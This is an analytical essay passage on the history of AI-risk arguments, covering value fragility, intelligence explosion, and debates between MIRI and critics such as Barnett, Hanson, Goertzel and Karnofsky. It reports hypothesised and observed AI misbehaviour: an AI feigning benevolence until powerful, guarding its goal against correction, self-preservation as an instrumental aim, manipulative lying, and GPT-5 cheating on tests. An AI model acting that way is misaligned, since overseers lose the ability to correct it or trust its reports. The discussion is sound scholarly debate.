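People's values also differ, which is a harder problem for the claim. If a small difference in values can make the future worthless, then a future that perfectly matched one person's values might be worthless to their neighbour. Yudkowsky could reply that people share the essential values and differ only in less important ones. That may be true, but it is a claim about psychology that the examples of boredom and false discovery do not test.

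### An illustration with two goods

An invented example, not taken from any of the Institute's texts, shows how fragility could arise. Suppose people value two things, in amounts *x* and *y*, and the true value of an outcome is the square root of *x* times *y*. The two share 100 units of resources, so *x* + *y* = 100. The builders forget about *y* and tell the AI only to raise *x*.

| *x* | *y* | True value |
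|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 60 | 40 | 49.0 |
| 75 | 25 | 43.3 |
| 90 | 10 | 30 |
| 99 | 1 | 9.9 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 |

If an AI starts from an even split and moves *d* units, the true value is the square root of 2,500 − *d*². A weak optimiser that moves 10 units lowers the true value from 50 to about 49, while a strong one that moves all 50 reduces it to zero. The loss speeds up as the AI moves more units, and the last 10 account for 30 of the 50 points lost.

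A weak optimiser may even do good. If people begin with 20 units of *x* and 80 of *y*, the true value is 40, and an AI that raises *x* to 50 increases the true value to 50. Its builders would see the improvement they had hoped for. They would learn that their goal was wrong only when the AI could raise *x* further.

Four assumptions produce the collapse. The first is that neither good can replace the other, which is why the formula multiplies them. If the true value were the average of *x* and *y*, it would stay at 50 for every split. The second is that the goods compete for the same resources. If *y* needed none of the 100 units, the AI could raise *x* without reducing *y*.

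The third assumption is that the AI gives *y* no weight. An AI that gives *y* some weight, but too little, does much less harm. If it maximises *x* to the power 0.9 times *y* to the power 0.1, it chooses 90 units of *x* and 10 of *y*, and people keep 30 of a possible 50 units of value. The last assumption is that the AI is able and inclined to raise *x* to its maximum. An AI that stopped at 60 units of *x*, or that obeyed a rule to leave at least 10 units for *y*, would not reduce the value to zero.

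Whether each human value is irreplaceable is partly a matter of judgement. Consciousness seems to be, since happiness requires someone to feel it, but many other goods seem like things we could lose while the rest kept their value. The assumption that an AI's goal would compete with human needs for resources is easier to defend for a superintelligence than for a present-day machine, because a superintelligence could use nearly any matter or energy, including what people need to live.

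### The objection that a superintelligence would know better

Many readers thought the Institute was describing a superintelligence without common sense. When MinibearRex (2011) reposted the wishes essay for discussion on LessWrong, one reader proposed teaching psychology to an AI before asking it for anything it could misunderstand.

Richard Loosemore, an AI researcher, developed the objection in *The Fallacy of Dumb Superintelligence* (2012). He attacked a popular example in which people tell an AI to make them happy and it puts everyone on a dopamine drip. He argued that an AI able to outwit humanity would have to understand people extremely well, so it would know that they did not mean this and would be screaming at it to stop. If it could ignore such plain evidence of its mistake, it would make similar mistakes about everything else and be too incompetent to be dangerous.

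Rob Bensinger, who began working with MIRI at about that time, replied in *The Genie Knows, but Doesn't Care* (2013). He accepted that a superintelligence would understand human values, but argued that its programmers have to choose its goal earlier, when it is still a *seed*, a simple AI that will later improve itself. At that stage neither the programmers nor the seed fully understands what people value. The AI then keeps acting on the programmers' imperfect description of those values, even after it has learned enough to see the description's flaws.

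Bensinger argued that telling the seed AI to adopt better values once it is intelligent enough to understand them doesn't avoid the problem, because this instruction is also code that somebody has to get right. Yudkowsky had given much the same answer to "Do What I Mean" in 2006.

MIRI's 2017 technical agenda made the same point with the example of human beings, who can understand the process that created them without wanting what it "intended". People who learn that sex is pleasant because it led their ancestors to reproduce don't give up contraception.

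Bensinger's reply refutes the claim that understanding is enough by itself, but part of Loosemore's objection still holds. If builders managed to make an AI's actual goal "do what these people mean", every improvement in its understanding would make it serve them better. As in the dispute with Hibbard, the disagreement is about whether builders could give an AI that goal and know that they had. In 2013, neither side could point to a machine that followed ordinary instructions at all.

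### Barnett's challenge

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. It is a large language model, a system trained on an enormous amount of text to predict what comes next, then trained further to answer questions and follow instructions. People could ask it whether to blow up a building to rescue someone's mother, and it would answer no.

That October, Matthew Barnett (2023) argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* that MIRI should now consider the problem easier than it had before. He stated that MIRI had never predicted that an AI would fail to understand human values. His argument was about *value identification*, which he defined as producing an explicit function that distinguishes good outcomes from bad ones about as well as an ordinary person can.

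Barnett distinguished specifying a function that rates outcomes by human values from merely understanding those values, because an AI that understands them may lie about them or stay silent. GPT-4 gave its judgements openly. He expected that people would soon be able to describe any outcome to a later model, ask how good it was, and use the answer as the function's output. Somebody would still have to make a powerful AI care about maximising that function. But Barnett believed MIRI had considered both tasks hard, and he thought specifying the function now looked much easier.

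Yudkowsky replied in the comments that he had never, since 1996, thought a superintelligence would have trouble predicting which outcomes people would approve of. He distinguished an AI's predictions from its preferences, and wrote that the complexity of human values mattered because builders have to get those values into the preferences, which is harder and riskier than putting in something simple. He compared progress on prediction to making smoother ball bearings for a perpetual-motion machine. The machine might need good bearings, but people had failed to build one for other reasons.

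In May 2024 Yudkowsky added a note at the top of "The Hidden Complexity of Wishes", complaining that people were misrepresenting the essay as proof that MIRI had expected superintelligences to struggle to understand human values. He pointed out that the Outcome Pump is not an AI, and said that the essay was only about how complex the values themselves are.

Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at MIRI, remembered the old argument the same way. He recalled people saying that an AI could of course work out what "value" meant by reading Wikipedia and observing some humans, and that the hard part was making it care. He had also written that the "lion's share" of the problem was directing a powerful AI at any chosen goal at all, not choosing the goal.

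### What the old texts had claimed

The record supports Yudkowsky's position that his argument did not depend on an AI failing to understand human values. He had already conceded Hibbard's point about smiles in June 2006, more than sixteen years before GPT-4. "The Hidden Complexity of Wishes" says that a safe genie must *share* its user's values, and never suggests that knowing them would be enough. Bensinger's 2013 title, "The Genie Knows, but Doesn't Care", also grants that the genie understands.

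Barnett did not dispute any of that, and the record also supports much of his narrower claim. Soares wrote in 2016 that it would be "no easy task" to extract preferences safely from a model of a human. In a 2017 talk, he described the scene in Disney's *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. He called this "pretty realistic" as a fictional picture of AI, and the first difficulty he named was that Mickey's goal left out other things Mickey cared about. The broom is fully devoted to the goal it was given, so the failure is that Mickey did not specify the goal completely.

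Barnett also read Bensinger's 2013 essay more accurately than some people who cited its title against him. Bensinger's concern was that programmers would write the wrong goal into an AI and it would pursue that goal with complete dedication, not that it would ignore a correct instruction. If language models can help people write a better goal, part of this problem becomes easier.

Popular versions of the argument blurred the distinction between understanding human values and caring about them. Muehlhauser's 2012 retelling for general readers, *Value is complex and fragile*, likened an advanced AI to the Outcome Pump. He wrote that a mind which hadn't evolved with us "wouldn't know what not to do", and compared it to a cook who has to be told not to put squid or gamma radiation in a cake. A reader could reasonably conclude that the AI would lack common sense.

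One of Yudkowsky's colleagues acknowledged that neither of them had expected AI to handle language as well as GPT-3 or GPT-4 before it matched people in science generally. Barnett thought this explained why MIRI was pessimistic about writing goals down. If an AI learned to understand English only just before it became superintelligent, nobody would have time to use that understanding to make it safe.

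Yet MIRI had not claimed that people must write out every value by hand. The 2017 agenda said that directly programming a rule to recognise cats would be implausibly difficult, but that a system could learn to recognise them from examples. It proposed that AIs learn values in a similar way. Barnett concluded that complexity of value mainly shows that an AI must learn human values, and is little evidence about how hard it will be to make the AI safe. That is fair as a conclusion about complexity alone, but it doesn't settle whether what a language model learns is accurate enough to serve as a goal for a far more powerful AI.

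### Whether a model's judgement could serve as the goal

One commenter restated the dispute in terms of description length. If human values need a long description, a builder is unlikely to hit on them by chance. But a builder with GPT-4 can write a very short program that queries the model about what is good. Barnett agreed that this was a reasonably accurate summary of his position.

A defender of MIRI answered that "dial a random phone number and ask" is also a short program, and nobody thinks it would make a superintelligence safe. Others found the comparison unfair because a person on the phone is slow and lacks context, whereas builders could put a language model inside the AI to judge every decision. They are right about speed and context, but both the person and the model learned to judge ordinary situations, so their judgment may be unreliable in the extraordinary ones the AI would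 be searching for.

In the calculation with two goods, suppose a judge gives the correct value for every split between 40/60 and 60/40, the only splits anyone has seen, but mistakenly rates 100/0 as excellent. Tests on familiar splits would not reveal the error. A strong optimiser would choose 100/0, because it picks whatever the judge rates highest, even when that rating is badly wrong.

The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer has argued that a superintelligence would have options people could not have imagined, and that human concepts would fit those options awkwardly. It would therefore be hard to instruct, even if it was willing to obey and did not take its instructions too literally. Conitzer admits that he can't give a direct example, because any option a person can describe is one a person has thought of. That makes the argument hard to test, though the comparison between people and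 less intelligent animals gives it some support.

Soares disagreed with Barnett on similar grounds. He did not think that ordinary people could directly name something safe for a superintelligence to maximise, so matching their answers to moral questions was not enough. When Barnett asked for a prediction, Soares suggested a test that he considered only indirect: training a model only on text from before 1990 and asking it what superintelligent machines should do. He did not expect upcoming models to invent anything like *coherent extrapolated volition* (CEV), Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal that an AI follow humanity's better-informed wishes.

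Barnett thought MIRI was now setting the standard too high. The wishes essay refers to the judgements "you would make", which suggests an ordinary person's judgements rather than an ideal moral philosopher's. Barnett also quoted a later post in which Yudkowsky said he was asking only for an AI that would not kill practically everybody, not for one with perfect values. By that standard, the fragility of human values matters less than it did in 2009, because people would still be alive in a future without boredom, even if it might disappoint Yudkowsky.

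### Why caring might be harder than understanding

A commenter asked why it should be so much harder to make a model adopt the right values than to have it find them when asked. Bensinger answered that reality "bites back" against false beliefs but not against bad preferences. An AI with mistaken beliefs about chemistry will fail at chemistry, and the same faults in its reasoning will probably hurt it elsewhere, so any process that makes it more capable tends to correct those faults. But an AI can be excellent at chemistry without caring about human welfare.

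A wrong purpose makes an AI worse at serving the people who built it, but not at anything else. This is also the reply to Loosemore, who expected an AI that was wrong about its purpose to be wrong about everything.

A commenter called 1a3orn objected that builders can penalize bad preferences as much as false beliefs by making half the training examples reward good behaviour. Corrections can also become more precise as training continues, so a model that first learns never to lie can later learn the exceptions.

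Bensinger replied with the example of an AI whose builders train it to maximise the amount of diamond in the universe. Suppose it instead acquires the goal of calculating digits of pi, and works out that making diamonds for now will serve that goal better. It then behaves exactly as the builders want, so training doesn't correct the goal. 1a3orn's method rewards good behaviour, but an AI with a bad goal can also behave well for as long as doing so serves that goal.

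The reply shows that training might fail in this way, not that it usually does. An AI has to be fairly sophisticated before it can want one thing and calculate that it should do another, and builders may be able to shape its goals before then. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, a researcher reports that models trained purely to predict text have remained predictors, rather than becoming agents with their own aims, even as they have grown much larger. The researcher has lowered their estimate of the chance of disaster by that route from 5–10 per cent to 1–5 per cent. The main problem of this kind in practice so far has been what the essay calls misaligned personas, in which a model takes on a character that behaves badly.

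Another commenter, VojtaKovarik, suggested that current models do care about people's preferences and that the hard part is making powerful AIs care *robustly*. Such an AI would have no competing goals and would still care in new situations and when pushing much harder for results. This view describes language models better than the view that they merely predict what people want. They often do what their users ask, and a system that only understood the request would have no reason to do it. But they don't do so reliably, as GPT-5's cheating on programming tests shows.

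### The 2025 book

Yudkowsky and Soares later argued in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025) that the main difficulty is how companies make AI systems, not listing what people value. Engineers don't write a modern AI's goals into its code. They use an automated process that repeatedly adjusts billions of numbers until the system's outputs score well, and they can't tell from those numbers what goals the system has acquired.

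Yudkowsky and Soares compare training an AI to evolution. Natural selection favored human ancestors who ate energy-rich food, and people ended up with a taste for sweetness. When people became able to make whatever they liked, they invented sucralose, which tastes sweet but provides no energy. It would have been hard to predict sucralose from what natural selection favored. Yudkowsky and Soares expect AIs to acquire similarly strange preferences from training, even if the company training them has good intentions.

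By the definitions in Yudkowsky's 2006 chapter, the book is mostly about technical failure, which he had already ranked as the harder problem in 2004. So he did not respond to Barnett's criticism by inventing the distinction between choosing a goal and building it into an AI. But the examples of the burning building, the broom and the missing boredom all involve goals that somebody failed to state fully, so readers who learned the argument from them had good reason to think that stating the goal was the main obstacle.

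Complexity still matters to the newer argument. If many different goals would lead an AI to behave well in training, and only a few of them would produce a good future, builders who can't control which one they get will probably get a bad one. The probability depends on how strongly training favours the goals they want. The comparison with evolution can't settle that, because companies train their models on a vast record of people explaining what they care about, and our ancestors evolved without any description of what natural selection was rewarding.

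## Why one mistake was expected to be final

People can usually correct their mistakes with a new technology. When an aircraft crashes, investigators look for the fault and engineers change the design. If builders could correct an AI the same way, a badly chosen goal might cause financial losses and even deaths, but it would not end the human race. The Singularity Institute therefore needed a reason to think builders would get only one attempt.

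The argument that one mistake would be final had two premises. The first was that an intelligence explosion would make one AI so capable, so quickly, that nobody could oppose it. The second was that this AI would be an *agent*, a system that acts in the world to achieve a goal. If either premise were false, people might still be able to recover. They could switch off an agent of ordinary ability, and they could ignore bad advice from a superintelligence that only gave advice.

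### How one AI could outgrow all opposition

In the 2006 chapter, Yudkowsky compared an intelligence explosion to a nuclear chain reaction. A uranium atom that splits releases neutrons, which can split other atoms. Whether the reaction grows depends on *k*, the average number of further splits that each split causes. In the first reactor, at the University of Chicago in 1942, physicists raised *k* to 1.0006, and the reaction then doubled about every two minutes. Yudkowsky thought self-improvement in an AI might have a similar threshold. If each improvement led on average to 0.9994 further improvements, the process would die out, but at 1.0006 it would keep growing.

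If each improvement leads to *k* more, one improvement brings *k* more in the first round, *k*² in the second, and so on. When *k* is below 1, the total is 1/(1 − *k*), which is about 1,667 improvements for a *k* of 0.9994. When *k* is 1.0006, the total has no limit. Yet the two processes would look much alike at first. The 100th round would bring about 0.94 improvements with the lower *k* and 1.06 with the higher.

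This calculation assumes that *k* stays constant, and it might not. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) argued that each advance makes AIs better at finding further advances, but that later advances take more effort because the easiest ones tend to come first. They admitted that the resulting speed of improvement was hard to estimate, but gave reasons to expect it to be high. They thought AI was limited by software rather than hardware, so by the time somebody wrote the software, there might be enough spare hardware to run many fast copies. They also argued that humans are only the first, and "possibly dumbest", species able to build a technological civilisation. An AI with humanlike research ability might therefore reach superintelligence before researchers and policy-makers could develop adequate safety measures.

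The point about human intelligence shows that an AI could probably become much smarter than us, but not that it would do so quickly. Yudkowsky addressed the speed more directly in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, a technical report included in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) with the two men's earlier arguments on the subject. ("Foom" is slang for very rapid self-improvement.) He asked how much thinking ability a system gains when it uses its existing ability to improve itself, which he called the return on cognitive reinvestment. He looked for evidence in human evolution, computer chess and the history of computer hardware. Human brains, for example, are only three or four times the size of chimpanzees' brains, but humans can do vastly more with them, which suggests that returns need not shrink quickly. Yudkowsky still treated the question as open,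 and asked people on each side to write their assumed returns as formulas so that historical evidence could rule some of them out.

An AI that only thinks well still has to gain power over the physical world. In the 2006 chapter, Yudkowsky suggested that a superintelligence might work out how proteins fold, order custom proteins from laboratories over the Internet, and persuade or pay somebody to mix them. The mixture would assemble simple molecular machines, which would build better ones. This route is speculative, and Yudkowsky did not expect people to foresee the one a superintelligence would choose.

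The premise about agency explains why such an AI would not let anyone repair its goal. In their paper, Yudkowsky and Shulman gave the example of Gandhi, who does not want to kill people. He would refuse a pill that would make him want to, because he can foresee that taking it would lead to killings. An AI that can predict the effects of changing its own code should protect its goal for the same reason. The Institute hoped to use this stability, since a Friendly AI might have to make a million changes to its own code and stay Friendly throughout, but an AI with a mistaken goal would protect that goal in the same way.

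An AI with a badly specified goal might also hide the mistake. Yudkowsky and colleagues suggested that an unsafe AI could pretend to be benevolent until it was powerful, because it could not achieve its goal if people destroyed it first. Its builders would then see nothing wrong while they could still intervene.

### Hanson's case for many competing firms

Robin Hanson doubted that any one project would get so far ahead. In a debate with Yudkowsky on *Overcoming Bias* in late 2008, he asked readers to imagine that they were venture capitalists considering UberTool, a fictional company whose tools are useful for improving one another. The company plans to keep most of its improvements secret until its costs are low enough for it to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of success.

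The closest real example he knew was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, though Engelbart never claimed he might take over the world. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to create a rapidly improving set of tools, and then led a skilled team that worked on the idea for years. In 1968 the team showed a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco the first mouse the public had seen, along with hypertext, video conferencing and e-mail. Engelbart had understood what computers could do long before most people, and his team was using its tools to build better tools. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed.

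Hanson didn't think Engelbart had missed some crucial idea. He argued that most tools also need "thousands of small insights", which usually come from a large community of people who build and use them. If AI is like this, a project that works in secret cuts itself off from most of the improvements it needs.

Hanson also listed conditions that affect how far the best competitor gets ahead of the rest. A lead tends to grow when winning once makes it easier to win again, or when quality depends on a few crucial choices. It tends to shrink when competitors can copy each other, share standards or buy what they need from each other. Our form of life seems to have eliminated every other form on Earth, but farming and industry produced much less unequal results. Hanson attributed the reduced inequality mainly to information leaking more easily, which he took as a good sign for the future.

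Yudkowsky agreed with the factors Hanson listed and added several, including what he called recursivity, or how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its own improvement. He thought recursivity helped explain why human brains took over the world and Engelbart's team did not. A mouse and a text editor help an inventor work but leave the inventor's brain the same, whereas an AI could improve the mind that does the inventing. He also suggested that an AI might seize poorly defended computers on the Internet and then defend them against other AIs. Hanson replied that he wasn't sure he understood recursivity and didn't see why an AI would gain more from its earlier successes than a human team with good tools.

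Engelbart's failure is good evidence about tools that help people make tools, but weaker evidence about a machine that could do all of the research itself, because his team never had one. Yudkowsky's comparison with human brains also has a weakness, because an AI company's competitors can hire away its staff, read its publications and buy its products, while chimpanzees could do none of these things with humans.

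If Hanson is right, an AI with a bad goal would exist alongside other AIs of similar ability, whose owners would have the means and a reason to stop it. It could still do great damage, but probably only locally. The larger question would be how groups with comparable power treat each other, since they might fight, steal or try to dominate one another. That weakens the case for treating accidents as a greater danger than human conflict.

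Hanson's argument has a gap, because some of the conditions that keep competitors evenly matched would also spread their mistakes. Firms that copy each other's methods may build AIs with the same hidden flaw. Having many companies would then offer little protection, especially if their AIs are more inclined to cooperate with one another than with people.

### What AI has done for AI research so far

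Neither man could measure the feedback loop in 2008, because AI systems did very little AI research. By 2026, AI systems were doing part of that research. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in September 2026 that it had found no sustained doubling of its research pace due to AI. The report appeared in a system card, a document in which a developer describes a model's abilities and risks. In the same month, Cunningham and colleagues judged that the feedback loops were still too weak to sustain themselves but were getting stronger.

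AI can be very useful to researchers without doubling their pace. Suppose programming takes 40 per cent of a research team's time and an AI makes it five times as fast. Programming then takes 8 per cent of the original time and everything else still takes 60 per cent, so the team finishes in 68 per cent of the time and works about 1.5 times as fast. Even if programming took no time, the team would work only about 1.7 times as fast. To go much faster, it would also need AI to choose the experiments, run them and interpret the results.

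In the reactor analogy, *k* seems to be below 1 and rising. Hanson would expect slow, widely shared progress of this kind, but Yudkowsky's theory also predicts it until *k* passes 1, so the evidence doesn't settle their dispute. A weak feedback loop among systems that still depend on people for essential parts of the work doesn't refute Yudkowsky and Shulman's paper, which was about an AI with humanlike research ability. The findings do count against the idea that an intelligence explosion follows as soon as an AI becomes useful in its own development.

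They also mean builders have had time to correct mistakes. OpenAI took about a week to trace the Hugging Face attack to its own agents, which would have been much too long if those agents had been doubling their abilities every day.

### Goertzel's objection to the "Scary Idea"

Ben Goertzel led the AI company Novamente and was trying to build *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), meaning AI that can handle as wide a range of problems as people can. The Singularity Institute had helped fund his open-source project, OpenCog, in 2008, and for a time he held the title of Director of Research there. Commenters on his blog posts about his work told him that creating an AGI without a proof that it was Friendly was equivalent to killing everyone. Goertzel answered them in October 2010 with a post titled *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, which the Institute for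 Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) also published.

The Scary Idea, as he defined it, is that anyone who advances towards AGI without a provably safe design is highly likely to bring about the involuntary end of the human race. Goertzel said he could not find a clear argument for this anywhere, so he put one together himself:

- A mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not be friendly to people.
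- Human value is complex and fragile, so an AI with only roughly human values might soon lose all respect for them.
- Once an AGI reaches a certain level, it is fairly likely to improve itself enormously in a *hard takeoff*, which people would have little hope of stopping.
- A hard takeoff is highly likely to end badly unless it starts from a provably Friendly design.

Goertzel accepted that the conclusion would make sense if these premises were true. He found the claim about random minds reasonably plausible but doubted the others. He considered human values fairly robust because they have changed a great deal over time and already take many forms. He thought a hard takeoff was possible but very unlikely before some AGI had obviously shown the general intelligence of a highly intelligent person. He expected progress towards that level to be somewhat gradual.

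During that time people could learn from simpler systems. Goertzel wanted researchers to build artificial toddlers, video-game characters and robot butlers, study their ethics as well as their intelligence, and develop a theory from the results. Humanity could then decide whether to go ahead, pause, or build what he called an "AGI Nanny" to watch over dangerous technologies. His best point was that the Institute had shown only that a disaster was possible, not that it was likely. Builders don't pick a mind at random, so we learn little about the chance of building an unfriendly one from how many could exist, unless we also know how reliably builders can produce the kind of mind they intend.

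Goertzel also doubted that anyone could prove an AGI safe. A proof about a real machine depends on the laws of physics, which scientists sometimes revise, and on a precise definition of safety, which nobody has. He suspected that any highly intelligent system running on realistic hardware would be partly unpredictable. His objection about physics applies to a stronger guarantee than the one the Institute had promised. Yudkowsky and colleagues wanted to guarantee what an AI was trying to do, not what would happen. For example, someone inspecting the chess computer Deep Blue might confirm that it searches for winning positions, but not that it will beat Garry Kasparov. Goertzel's objection about definitions still applies, because a guarantee that an AI is pursuing a goal is of little use if the goal is wrong.

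The Institute replied to the plan of learning from early systems by arguing that an unsafe AI might behave well on purpose while it was weak. Years of good behaviour from a robot butler would then be little evidence of how a superintelligence would behave. But an AI can do this only if it understands that people might shut it down and can plan around them, which an artificial toddler could not do. At some stage between the toddler and the superintelligence, AIs would presumably try to deceive people and do it badly. That stage could last for years if progress is gradual, and researchers would probably catch some of them, but it might be over in days in a hard takeoff. The reply is therefore much stronger for someone who already believes in a hard takeoff.

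Goertzel reversed the Institute's ranking, writing that he was "a lot more worried about nasty humans" using early AGIs for massive destruction than about hard takeoffs. This follows fairly naturally from his view that AI would develop gradually, which implies a long period in which AIs are powerful enough to be useful weapons but still do what their users want. Gradual development also gives people time to correct mistakes, but that helps more against accidents than against misuse, because careless builders want to find their mistakes while hostile users are getting the results they intended. Goertzel also saw a danger that combined the two, in which malicious people hurriedly build a superhuman AGI that then does harm of its own accord.

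His view differed from Hanson's. In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2* (2012), Muehlhauser agreed with Goertzel that the future was unlikely to contain a population of distinct AGIs competing for resources, but he denied that the Institute's case needed one. The case relied on *instrumental convergence*, the claim that AIs with very different final goals would share intermediate aims such as getting resources and preserving themselves. Even an AI with no rivals would pursue these aims, though if it grew slowly, people would have more chances to notice.

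### Karnofsky's proposal to build tools

People had repeatedly asked the charity evaluator GiveWell to assess the Institute. In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky, GiveWell's co-executive director, explained why GiveWell would not recommend it in a detailed critique, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012).

Karnofsky used the idea of a single attempt to argue against the Institute. He imagined that it had designed an AI with a supposedly Friendly goal, written what it believed was an airtight argument for its safety, and had 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people check the argument. If the Institute then switched the AI on, he thought the chance of disaster would still be above 90 per cent. He admitted that he had no tight argument for that figure, but his main reason was that complex plans usually fail when people can't test them and learn from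 the results. He quoted a LessWrong commenter, Wei Dai, who pointed out that cryptographers still publish mistaken proofs of security after decades of practice.

Muehlhauser (2012), in *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute*, agreed that building a Friendly AI was extremely hard, but argued that not trying would be worse because people would then almost certainly get an unFriendly one. This argument holds only if there is no safer way to build advanced AI, and Karnofsky thought there was.

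Karnofsky's alternative was a *tool*, an AI that gives people information and leaves them to act on it. Google Maps, for example, scores possible routes and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes it can change the settings or ignore it, and the program has no reason to trick anyone into taking it. He described both tools and agents as first calculating which action would score highest on some measure. An agent then carries out that action, while a tool explains it to the user. Since programmers can usually separate the calculation from the action, he expected them to be able to build a superintelligent tool too. People could even use it to help work out how to build a safe agent.

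This proposal challenges the Institute's premise about agency but not the idea of an intelligence explosion. A tool with a badly chosen measure of success would still recommend bad plans, but a person could reject each one before it was carried out.

In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, Yudkowsky (2012) answered that people would often be unable to judge the plans. Deep Blue can recommend moving a pawn, but its full reason is a tree of billions of possible moves. A more advanced system might recommend a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, and people would be unable to check that the protein would fold as predicted. They would then have to either reject a possible cure or trust the answer.

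Builders could ask the system to make its plans understandable, but then it would have to choose what to tell people by some measure of success, and that measure might also be wrong. Yudkowsky borrowed an example from a commenter, Viliam_Bur, in which a patient asks an AI for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The AI replies that death is certain and near, the patient commits suicide, and the disease is gone at no cost. The prediction is accurate because the patient believes it. If builders rewarded the AI for good outcomes instead of accuracy, it might lie to people to get them to act as it thought best.

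Karnofsky's tool differs somewhat from the example because it would choose a plan and then report it in a fixed way, without choosing its words for their effect on the reader. Such a tool would have less opportunity to manipulate people. But a fixed report on billions of chess moves would not help anyone understand them, and a system that explains things well has to predict what its readers will think. The more useful a tool's explanations are, the harder it is to keep influence over people out of the tool's calculations.

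Yudkowsky also disputed Karnofsky's claim that software normally works as a tool. A computer reallocates memory without its user's approval, a car adjusts its own fuel mix, and trading programs place orders within microseconds. People notice the programs that prompt them for input because those are the ones they deal with. Developers leave people out when consulting them is more trouble than their advice is worth. Muehlhauser expected developers of advanced AI to face the same pressure, and warned that if six teams were careful enough to build only tools, a seventh could still build an agent and destroy the world.

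Both sides were partly right about what developers would build. A company can now offer a language model as an assistant that answers questions and also connect the same model to software that lets it act. This supports Karnofsky's view that capable AI need not always run as an agent. But developers have also built agents, including the ones that attacked Hugging Face, so tools haven't removed the problem Yudkowsky worried about.

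Karnofsky had anticipated that somebody might build an agent to gain power. He thought such a person would be knowingly ignoring ordinary safety advice out of "shortsighted greed", and was unlikely to slow down to use the Institute's theories. He therefore recommended security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents. A greedy builder who takes a reckless risk doesn't intend the disaster, so it would still be an accident by the definition used here, and the ranking changes less than it may seem to. The accident would differ in kind from the Institute's usual example, because the builder would have turned down a safer option.

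### Karnofsky's doubts about the whole scenario

Karnofsky also thought the Institute's scenario depended on too many things happening together. Suppose it requires four claims to be true: that people will build an AGI, that it will try to maximise some goal, that nobody will be able to stop it, and that its goal will be harmful unless its builders take special care. If each claim has an 80 per cent chance of being true, assuming the ones before it are true, the chance that all four are true is only 41 per cent. The conclusion is then more likely false than true, even though each step is plausible. These numbers are an illustration and not Karnofsky's own.

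He particularly doubted that there would be a sudden jump from specialised AI to AGI. Specialised systems might first change the world so much that earlier theories of Friendliness became useless. Intelligence and Friendliness might also prove hard to separate in practice. As far as he knew, programmers judged Apple's assistant Siri by how helpful it was, so making it more intelligent also meant making it do what people wanted. He thought there was an over 90 per cent chance that the Institute's distinction between Friendly and unFriendly goals would end up seeming meaningless, irrelevant or unimportant.

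That prediction now looks too strong. Developers train language models to be helpful and capable at the same time, much as Karnofsky described, and ability and good behaviour have improved together in many ways. But ability does not guarantee good behaviour. GPT-5 could write working programs and still cheat on tests that contradicted its instructions.

Muehlhauser replied that the Institute's case rested on fewer assumptions than Karnofsky thought, and in particular did not require a hard takeoff. He argued that machines would eventually do most tasks because people can easily copy and modify them, and that these machines would not necessarily do what people like. He thought research could improve the odds, so people should start it early. He added that the change might be rapid even without an intelligence explosion. If the hardware for AI arrived long before the software, the world could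 go from one autonomous AI to 10 billion as fast as people could copy the program. He called the unused hardware a "computing overhang".

The overhang weakens Hanson's reassurance about local errors, because 10 billion copies of one program would all have the same mistaken goal. But this argument assumes that a great deal of hardware is idle when the software arrives, that the AI needs little enough computing power to run on it, and that the owners let it run before they have learned much about how the first copy behaves.

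Muehlhauser's broader argument is easier to defend than the original scenario, but it establishes less. Someone can accept that machines will do most of the world's work, that they may not do what people like, and that safety research is worth funding, yet still expect people to find and fix most mistakes as they go. That person has good reason to support the Institute's research without having any particular reason to consider accidents a greater danger than misuse.

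## Why careless builders were ranked above hostile ones

Someone could accept that goals are hard to specify and that one mistake might be final, and still expect terrorists or dictators to be the greater danger. The Singularity Institute answered this most directly in a short passage of the 2004 paper on coherent extrapolated volition. Yudkowsky wrote there that people occasionally asked him, "What if al-Qaeda programmers write an AI?" Al-Qaeda had attacked New York and Washington less than three years earlier.

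He replied that the AI would tile the solar system with tiny copies of the Qur'an. He sarcastically called this "much more worrisome" than a solar system full of tiny smiley faces, then wrote that the outcome would be exactly the same. He was more concerned about talented, well-meaning young university researchers with millions of dollars from investors, and he would turn to terrorists only when he had finished worrying about the researchers.

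Together with a statement near the start of the paper, the passage makes an argument in four steps:

1. Until builders know how to give a superintelligence the goal they intend, their intentions have no effect on the outcome.
2. Hostile and kind builders who lack this knowledge therefore cause the same catastrophe.
3. Academic and corporate researchers are far more likely than terrorists to build a superintelligence first.
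4. People should therefore worry about those researchers first.

Yudkowsky also thought that a team careful enough to specify an AI's goal correctly would probably have some moral caution. He saw talk of enemies as a tempting distraction from the technical work.

### When intentions make no difference

A builder's intentions can affect what a superintelligence does only through the goal that the finished machine has. A builder who doesn't know how to give the machine the intended goal won't get what he wants, whether his intentions are kind or cruel. The terrorist who wants a world under his religious law and the researcher who wants a world of happy people would both fail. Everyone would be dead in either case, though the builder's intentions might still affect whether the AI makes Qur'ans or faces.

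This reasoning leaves out the possibility that builders solve part of the specification problem. Anthropic trains its Claude models to avoid harmful behaviour, and they refuse many harmful requests, so the company's intentions have had some effect. A crueller company could have trained them differently. Yudkowsky could answer that a partly correct goal stops being good enough once an AI is very powerful, but that depends on the claim that human value is fragile. If an AI with a roughly correct goal would leave people a tolerable future, it matters a great deal who chose the goal.

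Intentions also affect whether anyone switches the machine on. A researcher who learns that nobody can specify a goal safely has a reason to stop, as Yudkowsky did in 2002. A would-be dictator has the same reason, since he must solve specification to rule the world, and otherwise the AI would kill him along with everyone else. A doomsday cultist who wants everyone dead has no such reason, because he can succeed without solving specification. In the 2004 paper, Yudkowsky called wiping out humanity the easier problem, because it takes only a few parts that happen to work and can together improve themselves.

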